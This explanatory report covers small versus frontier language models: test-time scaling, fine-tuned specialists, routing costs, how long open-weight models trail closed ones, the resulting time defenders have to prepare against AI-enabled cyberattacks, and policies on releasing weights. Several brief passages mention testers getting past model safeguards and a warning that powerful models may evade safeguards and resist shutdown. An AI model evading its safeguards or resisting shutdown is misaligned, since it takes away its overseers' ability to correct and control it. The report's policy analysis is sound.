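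Repeated attempts do little when the model lacks a fact, since it will usually lack it on every attempt. They can also do little to improve perception. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that, among models that read images, those with 2 to 8 billion parameters gained most from extra computation, but that extra computation lowered scores on a benchmark that tests only perception.

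Open-ended work lacks a reliable checker. A small model can draft 20 business plans, but choosing the best one takes judgement it may have lacked when writing them. Voting doesn't help either, because no two plans will be the same.

Even with a good check available, a model may choose badly. Yang and colleagues had each of five low-cost models write three programs for each of 100 contest problems and then pick one. The models submitted a correct program in 376 of 500 cases, fewer than the 419 they solved by answering once. At least one of the three programs was correct in 457 cases, and choosing the program that passed the most examples in the problem statement would have given 453 correct submissions. Most of the loss occurred because models failed to return a usable choice, an easily fixed fault in the procedure.

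Agents can't undo and retry some actions, such as sending an email, so Yang and colleagues had models compare several plans before acting or review their progress every two steps. Neither method raised the average score on app workflows or command-line tasks. Reviewing progress cut DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's successes on the workflows from 78 to 55 out of 160. Some of the other models often failed to produce a valid plan, so their results are weak evidence about whether planning would help a model that could.

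### Cost and waiting time compared with one call to a large model

Yang and colleagues also compared the five models with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. They counted the cost of every call, including those for checking. The best result from a low-cost model came from V4.1 Flash in all four fields:

| Tasks | V4.1 Flash's best method | Solved | Cost per task | Solved by Opus 5.5 | Cost per task |
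|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | picks one of three answers | 86.7% | $0.176 | 95.0% | $0.103 |
| Programming contests | one answer | 99.0% | $0.013 | 93.0% | $0.028 |
| App workflows | picks one of two plans | 51.2% | $0.020 | 92.5% | $0.097 |
| Command line | one attempt | 10.0% | $0.307 | 43.3% | $1.930 |

Extra attempts raised Flash's mathematics score by 10 points, but a single answer from Opus 5.5 scored higher and cost less. At DeepSeek's off-peak price, Flash's three answers would cost $0.088, slightly less than the one from Opus. In programming, Flash was cheaper without extra attempts. Opus also reached 99% once the evaluators installed a missing software library.

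Flash costs about a seventeenth as much per output token as Opus, but one mathematics answer from Flash cost half as much as one from Opus, so Flash must have written roughly eight times as many tokens. A cheap reasoning model may therefore lose much of its price advantage on its first attempt.

Waiting time depends on whether the attempts can run side by side. If a home computer writes 100 tokens a second, one attempt of 20,000 tokens takes just over three minutes, and 32 in a row take an hour and three quarters. Running them together is much faster if the machine has enough memory, and it also saves energy. According to *Sample Count Is Not Enough* (2026), eight attempts run one after another on Nvidia A100 processors used 4.6 to 4.9 times as much energy as the same eight in one batch. A cycle of writing and summarising can't be split up this way, because each round needs the previous summary.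 At 100 tokens a second, 2 million tokens in sequence would take five and a half hours.

Stopping weak attempts early also saves time. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) describes a method that uses the model's internal activity to estimate which attempts are going badly. With a 4-billion-parameter model on contest mathematics, it reached 70% accuracy in about 40% of the time that plain voting took to reach 65%. The method requires access to that internal activity, which users have with a downloaded model but generally not with a closed service.

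Small models can also beat larger ones under a time limit because they write faster. In *Timely Machine* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model beat versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters at a text adventure game when the game responded instantly and the limit was between 50 and 120 seconds. Models with 4 billion parameters or fewer did worse than the larger ones however long the game took to respond.

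A developer can also do the extra computation once, during training. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) had models write several solutions to each mathematics problem, check them and train on the ones that passed. In most settings, the trained models giving a single answer outperformed the original models using the same checking on every question.

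## When a specialised small model can replace a general frontier model

Training a small model for one job is another way to make up for its size. In several 2026 studies, specialised small models matched or beat frontier models on narrow text tasks, such as finding dates and parties in contracts. But those studies gave the frontier models no worked examples, and specialised models tend to do badly when the inputs or the task change.

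### How to specialise a model

A specialised small model can replace a general frontier model only if the task is narrow enough that someone can write down what a right answer looks like. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from Nvidia researchers, suggests finding such tasks by logging the requests that existing software sends to a large model, removing personal data and grouping similar requests. Its rule of thumb is that 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough to fine-tune a small model.

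Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on those examples. Most recent projects use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. If W is a table of parameters with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, LoRA adds the product of two thin tables, multiplied by a constant:

new W = W + constant × B × A

If B has 4,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,000 columns, together they hold 64,000 numbers, or 0.4% of the 16 million in W. Huynh and Pham (2026) say in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media* that the add-on is typically under 1% of a model's parameters.

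The last step is to test the model on real cases kept out of training. Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026) followed the whole procedure in *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, using hospital reports on head scans. The model had to identify which of four types of bleeding each report described. The researchers fine-tuned Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 2,000 real reports labelled by GPT-4o, then tested it on 100 other reports that three radiologists had labelled independently.

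The researchers scored the models by F1, which combines the share of a model's findings that are correct with the share of true findings that it identifies. A perfect score is 1. The fine-tuned model scored 0.845, GPT-4o 0.850 and the original Gemma 0.667. Gemma trained on 2,000 reports invented by GPT-4o scored 0.645, no better than the original.

The 0.845 is an average over four types of bleeding, two of which appeared in only five and six test reports. GPT-4o was also over two years old by then, so the result shows only that a small specialist can match an old frontier model.

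### The specialists of 2023

*BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a 50-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of financial and general text. Its developers reported that it beat the other models of similar size they tested. GPT-4 came out the same month. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares those two models with small models trained for a single task.

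| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small single-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of news and posts | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying headlines | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Answering questions that need calculation | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat the finance model on three of the four tasks without any financial fine-tuning. The single-task models still won clearly on headlines and names. However, the name-finding model scored 82.7 when its training documents resembled the test documents and 17.2 when it was trained on general data.

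Google's Med-PaLM 2, which was fine-tuned on medical questions, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4% when given the same five examples before every question. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), Nori, Lee and colleagues raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without changing its parameters.

Medprompt finds the five solved questions most similar to the new one and shows them to GPT-4 with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote earlier, leaving out any reasoning that led to a wrong answer. GPT-4 then answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and Medprompt uses the most common answer. The method did slightly better on questions that the researchers had set aside until the end (91.3% on average) than on those they used during development (90.6%), so they probably had not tuned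 it too closely to the development questions. Medprompt avoids retraining but still needs a collection of solved questions.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, tested small models on relation extraction, which means identifying how two things in a text are connected, such as a person working for a company. Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Good Clauses*, tested Olava Extract, a model trained to find 26 kinds of information in contracts. The table compares the F1 scores from these papers with those from the two medical studies.

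| Study | Task | Specialised model | Best frontier or hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansuri and colleagues | Type of bleeding in scan reports | 0.845 (Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters) | 0.850 (GPT-4o) |
| Huynh and Pham | Signs of anxiety in Reddit posts | 0.831 (a 110-million-parameter classifier) | 0.846 |
| Lincoln and colleagues | Contract details | 0.842 (Olava Extract) | 0.820 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
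| Christou and Tsoumakas | Relations in general text | 0.844 (Llama 3.2, 3 billion) | 0.693 (GPT-5.4) |

Small models have a large lead over frontier models in relation extraction, and one with only half a billion parameters scored 0.828. But GPT-5.4 was given no examples and ran at its default setting, without extra reasoning. Medprompt shows how much examples can help a general model. An older type of text classifier trained on the task also beat the frontier models, so the researchers credit the training rather than the small models.

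Much of the gain from fine-tuning comes from the model learning which answers the task allows. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model beat frontier models by 15 to 20 points at sorting documents into 51 fixed subcategories. GPT-5 gave subcategories that were not among the 51. The fine-tuned model's lead shrank to 7.4 points on real data, and software that restricts a frontier model to the permitted labels might narrow it further.

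Olava Extract's lead is too small to mean much. The test used only 24 contracts, and Lincoln and colleagues work for Onit, the company that developed the model. They also ran the model on two data-centre processors, so it is small only in comparison with frontier models.

Fine-tuning helps with coding when the model needs to know a company's own code. *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on private code completed it better than untuned models, even when the untuned models could look up the same information. It answered in about a second, while two larger models took 30 seconds or more. Reviewing code is harder, and *CodeReviewBench* (2026) found that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model for it raised scores by at most 3.3 points and lowered them for some versions.

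Small models are similarly limited in finance. On *FinGREAT* (2026), a financial benchmark, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 92.8% and an untuned 9-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 78.7%, so fine-tuning would have to add 14 points to close the gap. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well models find errors in financial documents. A 7-billion-parameter finance model beat the general model it was built from but reached an F1 of only 15.8%, while GPT-4o scored between 38% and 52% depending on the type of error. Training on related tasks, such as answering questions or summarising, did not help the models find errors.

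### The argument for small models in agents

An agent calls a language model many times during a task, often for something as simple as choosing a tool or filling in a form. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* argues that small models should handle most of these calls. In 2025, it counted most models under 10 billion parameters as small.

According to the paper, small models are already good enough for such calls, and a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. Small models also suit the work better, because the surrounding software requires answers in one exact format and fine-tuning can teach a model to answer only in that format. Each logged call can become a training example for the next version, and the agent can still call a large model when it needs one.

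The most common objection is that a larger model of the same generation understands language better, so it will do better even on a narrow task. The paper replies that fine-tuning and extra reasoning can make a small model reliable enough, and that agents break their work into steps too simple to need broad understanding. But the agent also has to choose those steps and notice when one goes wrong, and in the phone test described earlier, the smaller models did worst on ambiguous requests.

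The paper also overstates some of its evidence about capability. It says that DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model outperforms Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but in the DeepSeek results given earlier, it did so only in competition mathematics.

The second objection is that a company's own specialist model may cost more to run. A provider with many customers can keep its machines busy, while the company's model may sit idle for much of the day and still need staff to maintain it. The paper accepts that these costs may outweigh the savings in some cases, and that large models may stay dominant simply because the industry has already invested so much in them.

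The researchers estimate that small models could handle 60% of the calls in MetaGPT, an agent system that imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator and 70% in Cradle. They based these estimates on what each agent uses its model for, without replacing any of the calls. The savings could be smaller than these shares suggest if the remaining calls are the longest ones.

### When specialisation pays

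A specialised model is most likely to be worthwhile under these conditions:

- The task is stable. A company that changes its document categories every month would have to collect examples and retrain each time.
- There are plenty of real examples. Mansuri and colleagues' model matched GPT-4o only with the full 2,000 reports. *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (2025) describes a contest with only 64 training examples, too few for much fine-tuning, in which the ranking of open-weight models followed their size almost exactly.
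- Someone can check the output cheaply. A lawyer can compare an extracted clause with the contract in seconds, but checking legal advice may take as long as writing it.
- The volume is high enough to keep the hardware busy.
- The data has to stay private. Hospitals, for example, generally cannot send patient records to an outside service. They should first try an untuned model, since *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) found that open-weight models came close to expert annotators on medical reports without task-specific training.

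In the contract study, Olava Extract costs less than Gemini 3.1 Pro only at sufficient volume. Lincoln and colleagues put its cost at $0.018 per contract when it processed all 24 together, but this figure seems to include only one of the two processors. At their price of $4.01 per processor-hour, two processors cost $8.02 an hour, or about $0.036 per contract. Gemini cost $0.187 per contract, so a company would need to process about 43 contracts an hour to break even, roughly a fifth of what the two processors can handle. If Olava Extract processed contracts one at a time, each would cost about $0.29. None of these figures includes the cost of building and maintaining the model.

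### Signs that it will fail

The most common danger is that a small model may fail on unusual inputs, which an ordinary test may not reveal. In Huynh and Pham's data, 69% of the posts labelled as showing anxiety contained the word "anxiety" or a variant. When the researchers deleted these words, a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model lost 25.4 points and a frontier model lost 8.6. The small model had relied heavily on the keyword, so it would be least useful for people who have not yet named their condition.

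Missing information causes similar trouble. In *RealFin* (2026), which tests financial questions that leave some conditions unstated, general models did best overall and finance-specific models did worst. *ContractEval* (2025) found that models were much less accurate on uncommon or long contract clauses, which are also likely to be the rarest in training sets.

Changing requirements are the other main warning sign. *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (2025) notes that fine-tuning trades some general ability for the target skill, and that developers have to repeat it for every new model or subject. A specialist can also confuse versions of a task. One of Christou and Tsoumakas's models, trained on several sets of labels, scored only 0.28 when its instructions included no examples, because it used labels from the wrong set.

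### Sending difficult cases to a larger model

A company does not have to choose one model for everything. With routing, a small model handles the easy cases and passes the rest to a large one. Suppose the small model costs $0.20 per million tokens and the large one $5, the small model tries every case first, and it passes on 20% of them. If both models use the same number of tokens per case, the average cost is:

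$0.20 + 20% × $5 = $1.20 per million tokens

That is 76% less than sending everything to the large model. But if the small model wrote eight times as many tokens, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did on mathematics problems, its first attempts would cost $1.60 and the average would rise to $2.60.

When a small model passes some cases to a large one, the quality of the results depends on which cases it passes on. Suppose there are 100 cases of 10,000 tokens each. The small model gets 80 of them right, and the large model gets 95% right, whichever cases it receives.

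| Routing | Small model's wrong answers passed on | Small model's right answers passed on | Cost | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | $1.20 | 99% |
| Random | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | $1.20 | 83% |
| Overconfident | 5 of 20 | 0 of 80 | $0.45 | 85% |
| Fairly accurate | 15 of 20 | 8 of 80 | $1.35 | 94% |
| Cautious | 19 of 20 | 32 of 80 | $2.75 | 96% |
| Large model only | – | – | $5.00 | 95% |

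Random routing costs the same as perfect routing but gets 16 more cases wrong. Sending a case to the frontier model when the small model's answer was right wastes five cents, while keeping a wrong answer leaves a mistake that someone may have to fix. The cautious router costs $1.40 more than the fairly accurate one and makes about 2.6 fewer mistakes, so it is the better choice if a mistake costs more than about 54 cents.

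The router needs a way to detect bad answers. For code, it can check that the answer is valid code and then run tests. For extracted text, it can check that the quoted words appear in the document. The small model's own confidence is a weaker signal, because a model that relies on keywords may be just as confident when a keyword is misleading. A company should therefore send the large model a random sample of the cases the small model keeps, to find mistakes the router misses.

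## How much time the lag gives to prepare

While open-weight models lag the frontier, a dangerous ability exists only on machines that its developer controls, which gives people who defend computer networks or regulate AI time to prepare. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, anyone can download the model, and it can't be withdrawn. The preparation window is the time between defenders gaining access to an ability and its appearing in a downloadable model. The earliest outside users of Claude Mythos Preview had about five months before an open-weight model could write attacks on software flaws nearly as often as it could.

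### Why the window opens and closes

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute the lag to the falling cost of training. Better chips and methods make a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements let the biggest spenders train better models for the same money, so they usually reach a dangerous ability first and smaller developers follow. Pilz and colleagues call the time in between a critical period, and want governments to require large developers to test for such abilities and share what they find.

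In the basic model, everyone has to train their own system, so an ability spreads gradually. Publishing a system's weights removes that wait for everyone at once.

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the lag an adaptation buffer. She thinks governments can hope to track the frontier, because training the best model takes an enormous cluster of chips. But she thinks they can't permanently contain any given ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, because reproducing it gets cheaper every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until the authorities have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. She proposes using the buffer to make society harder to harm.

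AISI applies the idea to cybersecurity and counts the time to prepare from when defenders can use the best closed models. Toner's buffer can start earlier, as soon as someone can clearly see a capability coming. She thought it had already started for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were close to being able to do this.

### Estimating the window

1. Name a capability narrow enough to test. "Hacking" is too broad, because open-weight models trail by different amounts on short tasks and long attacks.
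2. Find the date on which the defenders in question gained access.
3. Estimate when a downloadable model will match the capability, by adding the shortest and longest plausible lags to the closed model's release date.
4. Subtract the time the defenders need to act.

As a formula:

time left = date of the open-weight match − date defenders gained access − time needed to act

Anthropic announced access to Mythos Preview for selected partners on April 7, 2026. Figueiredo (2026) reported on June 4, in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, that a growing list of financial firms was gaining access, and that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, put open models perhaps five to seven months behind the frontier. The table compares a partner that started in April with a firm that started in June. It assumes each needs 120 days to replace vulnerable equipment, an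 invented figure.

| Lag | Basis | Expected match | Time left, access on April 7 | Time left, access on June 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | AISI's short tasks; CAISI on GLM-5.3 | August 7, 2026 | 2 days | 56 days too late |
| 5 months | Strait's lower figure | September 7, 2026 | 33 days | 25 days too late |
| 7 months | Strait's upper figure; AISI's simulated network | November 7, 2026 | 94 days | 36 days |
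| 10 months | AISI's upper figure for 2025 | February 7, 2027 | 186 days | 128 days |

GLM-5.3 provides a partial check, because in Anthropic's test it wrote working attacks on software flaws nearly as often as Claude Mythos. If its weights had been released by September 17, when CAISI published its assessment, the window for that skill lasted at most 163 days. The April partner would have finished at most 43 days early, and the June firm would have been at least 15 days late.

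Defenders may still have time to prepare for long attacks, where Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both fell well short of the best closed models. No published test shows an open-weight model matching Mythos Preview on long attacks by December 3, 240 days after the partners got access. But nobody seems to have published such a test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and defenders normally learn that an open-weight model has caught up only after someone tests it.

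These lags may not hold for a jump as large as the one Mythos Preview made, but an organisation should still plan with the shortest lag in the table. If the lag turns out to be four months, an organisation that planned for seven could be exposed for three months, while one that planned for four would be ready in time.

### What makes the window shorter or longer

How long an organisation has to prepare depends on when it gets access to the closed model. One that never gets access can't test its systems with the model, but it still benefits when others find flaws and publish fixes. Wider access lets more defenders start preparing early, but it also gives more people a chance to misuse the model and gives rivals more text to train on. By limiting Mythos Preview to a small group, Anthropic probably gave that group more time to prepare and left most other organisations with almost none.

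Attackers may not have to wait for an open-weight model if they can get past a closed model's safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its testers found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they examined, although the effort needed differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Good safeguards on a closed model therefore preserve some of the time to prepare, but they do much less once the weights are public.

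The cost of hardware delays attackers less than one might expect, because they can rent the data-centre processors that Kimi K3 needs or pay a host to run it. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt to attack a simulated network would cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker who fears that a host will notice needs a private machine, and perhaps a smaller model. Fitting a model onto one gaming card added about five months to the lag on Epoch AI's general index. If hacking skill follows the same pattern, people at home would get it 9 to 12 months after the frontier, and groups that can run the largest models would get it after 4 to 7 months.

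Theft of a model's weights can end the preparation window without warning. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A thief would probably keep the copy private, so most attackers would gain nothing, but defenders would not know that the strongest attacker already had the model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated machines to make theft harder, and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

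Those measures are part of a broader delay in which Anthropic has put off pre-training its next model until at least January to work on safety and security, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The delay gives everyone more time before the next jump in ability, but it doesn't add time to prepare for abilities that Anthropic's current models already have.

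A released model can also become more dangerous later. Toner worries about new techniques that suddenly make downloaded models much better at hacking. An early test that finds a model harmless may be wrong, as the first Japanese score for GLM-5.3 was.

### What defenders did with the time in 2026

Early access to Mythos Preview let some organisations start defensive work. Financial regulators asked for more information about frontier models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to get basic security in order and use AI in their defences.

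None of this shows how many vulnerable systems their owners have fixed. Patches also take time to reach users, and an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox. Beyond early access, Toner suggests training and support for critical infrastructure operators, security software that incorporates each new model's abilities before attackers can get them, and plans for recovering from a large attack.

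Before the dangerous knowledge was public, AI companies privately warned the American government of discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. On December 2, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced the disclosures and said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to encryption that should resist quantum computers.

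CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the agency told operators to isolate and monitor any system they can't fix immediately. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies said they were helping organisations make the change. The time to prepare depends on keeping discoveries secure as well as models, and the article notes that someone could steal discoveries from the companies.

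### When preparation takes longer than the lag

The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. New encryption can't protect files they have already copied. If an organisation's records have to stay secret for ten years, and switching to new encryption takes three, it has to start at least thirteen years before anyone can break the old encryption, which is far longer than any lag between AI models.

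For biological threats, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring diseases more closely and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. She stresses that she isn't a biosecurity expert and offers these only as examples. A government might buy masks within a few months, but developing a universal flu vaccine would almost certainly take longer than any measured lag.

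A better model may not help defenders much either. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. In cybersecurity, by contrast, a defender with a better model can look for the flaws that a weaker model would find and fix them.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that people without a scientific background who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Writing a protocol is much easier than carrying it out, so the result doesn't show that a novice could make a pathogen. But it does suggest that governments should prepare before an open-weight model reaches the same level. It's unclear how long that would take, since AISI says its estimates of the lag in cybersecurity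 can't be applied to other abilities.

### Rules and proposals on releasing weights

On December 3, DeepSeek published a policy under which it may keep some future models closed. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes three levels, which DeepSeek applies separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| Level | Risk compared with other models | What DeepSeek requires |
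|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model in its comparison set | It may publish the weights |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier | Tests without safeguards, measures that preferably still work after release, possibly a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | No weights unless an internal analysis documents a safety margin |

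All three levels depend on what other developers have released. If Moonshot publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek can publish one almost as strong under L1. An ability that counts as L3 today drops to L2 when the frontier advances. The policy can therefore preserve time to prepare, but it doesn't permanently rule out any ability. It also relies on DeepSeek's own judgement. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, the company says it bases its red lines mainly on expert opinion and an emerging international discussion.

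The same article reports that Alibaba and Tencent have released models with reduced hacking ability. It also cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

The Chinese government has backed open models without promising to tolerate every release. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that President Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a July 2026 speech. Webster thinks Beijing hasn't decided how to balance the two. In September, a Chinese standards committee warned that the most powerful models may get around their safeguards and resist shutdown. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, had already cautioned that state support for open weights might not last.

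The European Union has binding rules, although they aren't specific to open weights. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, with lighter duties for freely licensed open models. The lighter duties don't apply if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of such models have to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can order a model off the market, but that wouldn't remove copies people have already downloaded. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, though the Commission can also designate models individually.

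In the United States, no federal law in force by early December appears to forbid publishing weights, but there are several proposals:

- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and a regulator that can ban a dangerous model's release, according to UA.News.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that would review frontier models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, according to Import AI.
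- Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* would let closed companies cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they publish capable open-weight models on a fixed schedule, after independent risk tests.
- Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right points.

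A licensing system might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licence.

American rules have a more basic limit. They could bind Amazon, which publishes Ergo, but the strongest open-weight models come from China.

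### Whether to restrict open weights

Even people who worry about open weights accept that they have benefits beyond giving users privacy and control. AISI says that some of its own safety research needs access to the weights. DeepSeek says that open weights let outsiders check how a model behaves, and that users who can defend themselves with their own models depend less on any single system. Open weights also let hosts compete, which the Manhattan Institute says pushes prices towards the cost of computing.

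Those who want to restrict open release above a threshold argue that the decision can't be undone. A closed developer can block a dangerous use after discovering it, but an open developer can't. If a single attack could kill thousands of people, waiting for evidence of harm is a bad policy. Anthropic and Google sell closed models and would gain from limits on open competitors, so their proposals deserve some suspicion. But DeepSeek has adopted a threshold even though it has a commercial interest in openness.

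The main objection is that restrictions take great effort and are hard to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that limiting nuclear weapons took a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those limits were partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Model weights, by contrast, are easy to copy, and a restriction in one country may only move publication to another.

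Others would leave release mostly open and concentrate on defences. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) recommend reducing the harm caused by a given level of AI diffusion, as a complement to controls, because diffusion gets harder to control as the number of developers grows. ICLE's *You Can't Export Control the Future* expects AI security to look more like fraud prevention than arms control. This approach works only if the defences are ready in time. Toner, who favours it, says she doesn't like our chances if AI advances very quickly and several threats arrive together. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

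Others think that openness adds little risk. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models are not inherently more dangerous than equally powerful closed ones, and that government restrictions on innovation are currently the greater danger. AISI found flaws in every closed system, which gives this view some support. But Anthropic's researchers broke GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of their tests and never broke Claude's, and a company that hosts a closed model can at least ban customers it catches misusing it. Open weights probably add little risk for abilities that are already widespread, and more for new ones that only a few closed models have.

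The disagreement is fairly narrow in practice. Toner opposes trying to contain abilities indefinitely but supports keeping new frontier models private for a while, and DeepSeek, which defends openness, now considers staged releases. A delay does ordinary users little harm, because they get the same model somewhat later, but its length has to fit the threat. The two weeks that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 would be enough to warn software makers and fix a few urgent flaws, but not to complete the 120-day programme in the example. A short delay would achieve almost nothing against a biological threat that takes years to prepare for, and the case for withholding the weights altogether is strongest there.

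## Forecasting whether the gap will close or widen

How much time defenders will have depends on whether the lag shrinks or grows. Most forecasts of this are too vague to check, but one included an exact date.

### A forecast for December 3, 2026

On June 22, 2026, Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, published the forecast *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. It plotted how many months open-weight models trailed closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since about summer 2024, and a straight line fitted to it reached zero on December 3. On that day, Raschka found the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind.

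Dborin himself doubted the line. He repeated the calculation on 18 of Artificial Analysis' benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months. Much of the improvement came from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, it had grown moderately. He concluded that one could predict parity by Christmas or a steady lag of five months, depending on the measure.

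Fitting a straight line to a shrinking lag guarantees a forecast of parity, because a falling line always reaches zero, and the data determine only the date. Suppose the lag was 9.8 months in December 2024, as *How far behind is open-source AI?* found, and about 3 months in June 2026. A straight line through those two points gives a lag of three weeks in December 2026 and zero in February 2027, then puts open-weight models in the lead. A curve that falls by the same percentage every month fits those points equally well, but it gives a lag of two months in December 2026 and never reaches zero.

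The comparison with Raschka's count is imperfect because he used a related index, the Progress Index, and measured the lag on a single day. One strong open-weight release the day before could have cut his figure sharply. His 93 days also don't confirm Dborin's flat average, since one general index can't stand in for 18 separate benchmarks. But a June forecast that the lag on the Intelligence Index would stay within its 2026 range of 2 to 3.5 months would have come close to Raschka's figure.

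### Other forecasts and how they have fared

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models, expects open-weight models to keep trailing. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (February 2026), he wrote that a lasting lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely outcome, but gave no percentage. CAISI's later estimates of six and eight months fall within that range, while Epoch AI's estimate of four months and Raschka's of three fall below it.

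Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (April 2026) predicts that American closed labs will draw clearly ahead. It also predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will run short of money, possibly before the end of 2026, and that this will affect their models three to nine months later. Raschka's count shows no widening so far, but the effect of any funding trouble might not appear until autumn 2027, so it's too early to call the funding prediction wrong.

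According to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in July that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Moonshot launched Kimi K3 days later. The statement held, since K3 still fell short of the best closed models, but K3 came closer than the wording suggested.

In August, Cloutier and colleagues, writing for the same firm, described the gap as cyclical. A closed laboratory finds a new method and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. Each catch-up has taken about half as long as the one before. If that continued, the next would take about two and a half to three months. However, the same pattern implies that the gap will widen abruptly when a closed laboratory makes its next discovery.

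In May, CAISI published trend lines for the leading American and Chinese models, with the American line roughly eight months ahead. The lines describe the past, but extending them gives a roughly constant lag. In July, the blogger thezvi expected an open-weight model to match Claude Mythos Preview, including its unusual hacking ability, within a few months. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing individual attacks, but no published test shows an open-weight model matching it on long attacks.

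People also tend to misjudge the trend just after a strong release. When K3 launched, Alberto declared the lag to be zero in *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet*, whereas Raschka puts it at 95 days. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people kept describing Chinese models as catching up over the last year, even though evaluations consistently put them behind. The lag is lowest on release days, so a forecaster who starts from one sees the lag drop but not grow again.

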